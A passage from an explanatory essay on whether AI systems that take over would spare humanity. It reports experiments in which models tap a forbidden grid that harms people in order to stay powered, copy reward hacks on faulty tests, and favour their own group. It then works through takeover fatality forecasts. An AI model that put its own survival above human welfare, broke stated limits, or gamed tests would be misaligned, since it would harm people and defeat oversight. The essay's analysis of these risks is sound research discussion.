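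Human groups shift in the same direction, which slightly supports using human group decisions as a guide. The shift is also mildly bad news for individuals, since a coalition might accept some deaths for the sake of humanity as a whole. But the dilemmas involve trading some people's lives for other people's, whereas a coalition would be weighing people against its own goals.

An experiment in *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) comes closer to that choice. Four copies of a model had to keep themselves powered for 13 turns. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another or tap a grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The instructions said that tapping the grid was forbidden and directly harmed humans.

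The 11 models behaved very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid, even when power was scarce. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it about 31 times per run, out of a possible 52, when power was scarce, and still about 20 times when every agent started with enough power to survive. Hardly any agent gave power to another. Many of the agents that didn't tap the grid ran out of power, although in the scarce setting sharing the battery equally would have kept all four running.

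These were 2024 and early 2025 models, and they may have treated the exercise as a game. But the results are evidence against assuming that AI systems will cooperate just because everyone would gain. They also suggest that which models are in a coalition could matter more than how scarce resources are.

Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In one experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4 per cent after seeing only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

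Warnings worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one honest agent's warning and to 2 after two warnings. But 82 per cent still cheated after a warning when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted.

A rule that protected people might collapse in a similar way if one member of a coalition broke it and nobody objected. The parallel is loose, partly because these agents may have copied the cheat only to learn how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Not every model copied the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

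Agents also learn from their group how to treat outsiders. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted agents into groups with meaningless names and had them divide ten points between a member of their own group and an outsider. When the agents could keep no points for themselves, most models strongly favoured their own group based on the name alone. When they could keep points, this favouritism typically fell from about six points to two. Choices in which the models gave up nothing were a poor guide to AI behaviour, much as the sinking-boat dilemmas are a poor guide to how much people would give up for animals.

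What agents had seen their group do mattered more. After watching members favour one another for ten rounds, most models did the same, even towards strangers. When Chen showed them an invented history in which their own group favoured outsiders, all 15 OpenAI models favoured outsiders too. If AI systems in power behaved like this, the rest could copy how the first few treated people. The newest models seemed to be an exception after real rounds of play, when GPT-6 Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra too responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of groups favouring their own.

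## A worked forecast

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can establish the odds of AI killing everyone. Forecasters have to guess, but they can split the guess into parts so others can see which parts have evidence and which assumptions produce the answer.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt did this in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which he calls low-effort and very speculative. He supposes that misaligned AI systems have already seized power. He puts the chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. He also thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the systems were racing one another. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore:

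0.85 × 0.80 = 68 per cent

He rounds this to 70. He also sees perhaps a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, strong enough for the systems to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it. Such a motive would probably overcome most of the obstacles. Allowing for it cuts the chance of failure from 20 to 15 per cent and raises the result to 72 per cent.

In the other 28 per cent of cases, industrial expansion could kill most people. Greenblatt lowers this to about 25 per cent, partly because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. He puts the chance that expansion kills literally everyone at 15 per cent. Another 4 per cent comes from AI systems that actively want people dead or want to change them in ways as bad as death, and 5 per cent comes from the takeover itself:

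15 + 4 + 5 = 24 per cent

He rounds the chance of extinction to 25 per cent. If humanity avoids extinction, he still expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51 per cent

He puts this at about 50 per cent. Much of it comes from the takeover, which he thinks would kill about a quarter of people on average if industrial expansion did not kill everyone. He found some reassurance in human coups, which usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people. Commenters replied that coup leaders need people to rule over and AI systems would not, which weakens the comparison considerably.

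Greenblatt has revised these numbers before. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent. He evidently made this large change without any decisive new evidence, even though he had thought hard about the question.

All these figures assume a takeover. If, for illustration, the chance of a takeover were 20 per cent, a 25 per cent chance of extinction after one would add only 5 percentage points to the overall risk of extinction.

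### Taking out trade

Greenblatt's 85 per cent includes cases where an AI's motive is unrelated to care. An AI might keep people alive because it expects to meet aliens who would trade something for them. It might also do so as part of an "acausal trade", a proposed kind of deal between parties that cannot communicate, in which each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

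The treatment of animals is no guide to such motives, because no outside power has ever offered to pay humans for sparing frogs. It bears only on the part of the 85 per cent that comes from care. In a comment on his notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the necessary sense at roughly 50 per cent. He later added that trade mattered more, but that both were more than 50 per cent likely. If care has a 50 per cent chance and is independent of trade, the chance t of a motive from trade must satisfy:

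1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − t) = 0.85

This makes t 70 per cent. Without trade, and with the same 20 per cent chance that the motive is not enough, the 68 per cent becomes:

0.50 × 0.80 = 40 per cent

A forecaster arguing from conservation alone should therefore start from about 40 per cent, or slightly more, even if she accepts all of Greenblatt's other guesses.

### Four factors for a coalition

For an AI coalition, the argument from care has four parts, and all of them have to hold:

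P(acceptable outcome) = care × willingness × coordination × acceptability

Each factor is a probability that assumes the ones before it hold. Willingness, for example, is the chance that, if some members care, they would give up enough to spare people. The table defines each factor and shows how far the human record can inform it.

| Factor | Meaning | Evidence from the human record |
|---|---|---|
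| Care | At least some members care about people | Proof that a powerful species can care about weaker ones, but nothing on how often other minds would |
| Willingness | What those members would jointly give up covers the cost of sparing people | Estimates of how much people give up for other species, though usually when protection takes a far larger sacrifice |
| Coordination | The coalition agrees to spare people and carries it out | Good evidence that decision rules matter, but little on how well AI systems can enforce agreements |
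| Acceptability | People would accept the lives they are left with | Many cases of what keepers do to animals, none involving a species that can refuse in words |

The human evidence is most encouraging on willingness. Sparing people might take a billionth of output, and people probably give thousands of times that share of their own output to other species. However, racing could make the share needed to spare people much larger.

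On coordination, California's egg vote and the mouse experiment point in opposite directions, because the result depends so heavily on the decision rule.

Whether an outcome is acceptable depends partly on the standard a forecaster chooses. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, an online poll from December 2025, 21 people chose the mildest scenario they would still call "doom". The options included an AI that keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever, and one that takes control without bloodshed and sets up a surveillance state in which human welfare rises quickly. About 80 per cent of respondents did not count losing power to AI as doom in itself. The sample is far too small and self-selected to represent the public, but the answers show that people who agree on what would happen can still disagree on whether it would be acceptable.

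### Three readers

The next table shows the calculation for a reader who agrees with Christiano, one who agrees with Soares and one who is undecided. All the inputs are invented. They are meant to fit what Christiano and Soares have written, but neither has endorsed them.

| | Agrees with Christiano | Undecided | Agrees with Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 85% | 60% | 40% |
| Willingness | 90% | 70% | 50% |
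| Coordination | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| **The coalition keeps people, or something like them** | **54%** | **34%** | **18%** |
| Acceptability | 85% | 40% | 5% |
| **Acceptable outcome** | **46%** | **13%** | **0.9%** |

The reader who follows Christiano gives care a high probability because, in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano could see lowering the chance that an AI cares a little to 50 per cent, but not to 10. This reader gives coordination the lowest probability because Christiano worries about conflict between AI systems. The resulting 54 per cent chance that people are kept is close to the even odds Christiano gives that a takeover would not kill billions.

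The 40 per cent for care reflects Soares's concession that a tiny bit of care for something like humans is moderately likely, though it may seem high for a reader who agrees with him. That reader is also the most optimistic about coordination, because a single AI with a decisive lead would have nobody to negotiate with.

This reader has little hope that the outcome would be acceptable. Soares does not count an "optimised" imitation of humanity as the AI sparing anyone. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky list many ways an AI could care about people and still treat them badly. For instance, it might count nearly all living things equally as "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. The reader's final figure of about 1 per cent fits Soares and Yudkowsky's view in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping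 us alive?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

To see which factor matters most, one can start with the undecided reader's 13 per cent and change a single input at a time.

| Input changed | Result with the figure from Christiano's reader | Result with the figure from Soares's reader |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 19% | 9% |
| Willingness | 17% | 10% |
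| Coordination | 12% | 15% |
| Acceptability | 29% | 2% |

Acceptability moves the result by 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for care, 8 for willingness and 3 for coordination. This ranking depends on the inputs. If Soares's reader had put care at 2 per cent, using that figure would have cut the undecided reader's result to 0.4 per cent, a bigger fall than any in the table. But on these figures, Christiano's and Soares's readers disagree mainly about what a slightly caring AI would do with people, and less about whether it would care.

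The way humans have treated animals provides only indirect evidence on the factor that matters most here, which limits any forecast that relies on it.

The results also leave out deaths during the takeover. If a quarter of all people die then, as Greenblatt guesses, and the undecided reader has not already allowed for these deaths, a particular person's chance of reaching an acceptable outcome falls from 13 to 10 per cent.

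Trade works in the other direction. Suppose the undecided reader gives it an independent 50 per cent chance of getting people kept alive. The chance that care or trade does so is then:

1 − (1 − 0.34) × (1 − 0.50) = 67 per cent

This is close to Greenblatt's 70 per cent, so trade could explain much of the difference between a forecast based on animals and his more hopeful one. But the assumption that the two motives are independent is doubtful, because a race between AI systems could override both at once.

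### Forecasters who disagree

The commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* who put the chance of care from training at about 1 per cent shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions, but could not put the total chance that AI systems would have any reason to care above 10 to 15 per cent. Acausal trade with people in parallel worlds where developers had solved alignment added another percentage point. The commenter expected such worlds to be rare and to have little to bargain with. Trade with aliens added the most, 5 to 10 points, but the aliens would have to care about losing humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy beings instead.

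With 1 per cent for care and the undecided reader's other inputs, the chance of an acceptable outcome is about 0.2 per cent. No discovery about how humans treat animals could change this commenter's forecast much. The commenter also guessed that when some human-related aim survived training, the AI would 99 times out of 100 produce crude simulated people who praised its work all day. That guess is even more pessimistic about acceptability than the figure for Soares's reader.

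The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In a comment on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), a forum post about people who give great weight to the far future, he estimated that if humanity lost power to AI, its chance of surviving beyond 2100 would be more than 50 per cent, and perhaps 80 per cent or more. He reasoned that civilisation now uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so humanity could survive if a tiny fraction of AI systems cared about it a tiny amount.

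This argument covers what people use but not what an AI would lose by delaying its expansion, which Greenblatt thinks is probably the larger loss. MacAskill also considers only whether the species survives. The motives he lists for sparing humans include nostalgia, keeping promises to human allies, and wanting to run scientific experiments on people. A world where AI systems kept humans as laboratory animals would count towards his 80 per cent but fail the test of acceptability.

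Another objection, from a 2026 LessWrong reply to Greenblatt, is that a takeover attempt would probably kill either few people or nearly everyone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, so an AI that had not yet secured its position would have reason to kill them. Hospitals, power grids and armies also tend to limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths can rise steeply. The reply compared this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

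Its author put the chance that AI kills nearly everyone, perhaps leaving a few people in zoo-like conditions, at 29 per cent. The chance of killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people was 8 per cent, and the chance of killing fewer was 63 per cent. The author's figure for expected deaths after a takeover was 89 per cent, which one gets by leaving out the 63 per cent and assuming that half of people die in the middle group:

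(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ (29 + 8) ≈ 89 per cent

The calculation thus assumes that almost all the cases with few deaths are ones where no takeover succeeds. If AI systems do take over, the author expects near-extinction much more often than any other outcome, so the disagreement with Greenblatt is larger than the talk of two extremes suggests. Linch, a commenter on Hutchinson's post, came closer to describing two extremes after a takeover, finding death rates below 5 per cent and above 95 per cent both more plausible than something like 35 per cent, even in very violent takeovers.

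The animal record is some evidence against this view. Wild species have often lost half or more of their numbers without dying out. But most of these losses came from hunting and habitat loss over decades, and the animals posed little threat to anyone. When people have seen a species as a danger, as with the screwworm in North America or wolves in the western United States, they have sometimes removed it almost completely. Partial losses therefore seem more likely if people die as a side effect of industry than if an AI kills them to protect itself.

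### Common errors

Someone who uses the human record to fill in these factors can easily count one fact twice. If the undecided reader halves willingness because people will not pay much to improve chickens' lives, then halves acceptability because chickens live badly, the forecast drops from 13 to 3 per cent. But chickens live badly largely because people will not pay, so both reductions use the same evidence. A single reduction would give about 7 per cent. Christiano's reader could make a similar mistake by subtracting deaths from war between AI systems after lowering coordination to allow for such wars.

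Multiplying averages can make a forecast too gloomy. Imagine that some members of every coalition care, but that coalitions come in two equally common kinds. Those with strong concern have a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the other three tests, and those with weak concern have a 10 per cent chance. The average for each test is 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

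The correct answer is the average of the two kinds' chances of passing all three:

(0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 = 36.5 per cent

The first method doesn't account for the fact that passing one test makes passing the others more likely. A coalition willing to give up enough for people probably cares strongly about them, so it is also more likely to coordinate and to treat them well. A coalition that passes the first test has an 82 per cent chance of passing the second. Anyone who estimates each factor separately, without assuming that the earlier ones have gone well, will tend to set the later ones too low.

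A forecaster can support almost any conclusion by choosing which animals to consider. Looking only at giant pandas would suggest that AI systems will take devoted care of people, while looking only at broiler chickens would suggest crowded confinement. Neither animal's treatment is typical, because most threatened species receive no dedicated funding and most wild animals are of no particular use to anyone.

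A forecaster can avoid this by giving each case a weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems would treat people as favourites, as humans treat pandas, a 70 per cent chance that they would largely neglect them, and a 20 per cent chance that they would use them, as humans use chickens. If the chances of an acceptable life are 80, 30 and 2 per cent respectively, the overall figure for acceptability is:

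0.10 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.02 ≈ 29 per cent

Her forecast would have been 80 per cent if she had considered only pandas, and 2 per cent if she had considered only chickens. She might reasonably give chickens less weight, because an advanced AI could probably build machines that did any job better than people.

Forecasters also often make the mistake of treating survival as success. For the undecided reader, people or something like them survive in 34 per cent of cases, but the outcome is acceptable in only 13 per cent. For Soares's reader, the figures are 18 per cent and about 1 per cent. Greenblatt partly avoids this mistake by counting some changes to people as death, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of it. His survival figures can still include people living in shelters on a ruined Earth.

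One participant in Christiano's 2023 exchange with Soares worried that the public might wrongly imagine the survivors of an AI takeover living long and happy lives. People might think this if they heard that a takeover has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a trace of kindness in the AI accounts for much of the other 50 per cent. The participant noted that an AI that devotes a trillionth of its concern to kindness might devote as much to enjoying power over others, or to watching its enemies suffer. Christiano thought training would give AI systems much less reason to be spiteful than evolution gave humans. But he agreed that an AI's other preferences about people could outweigh its kindness, in which case some of the people it kept alive might have been better off dead.
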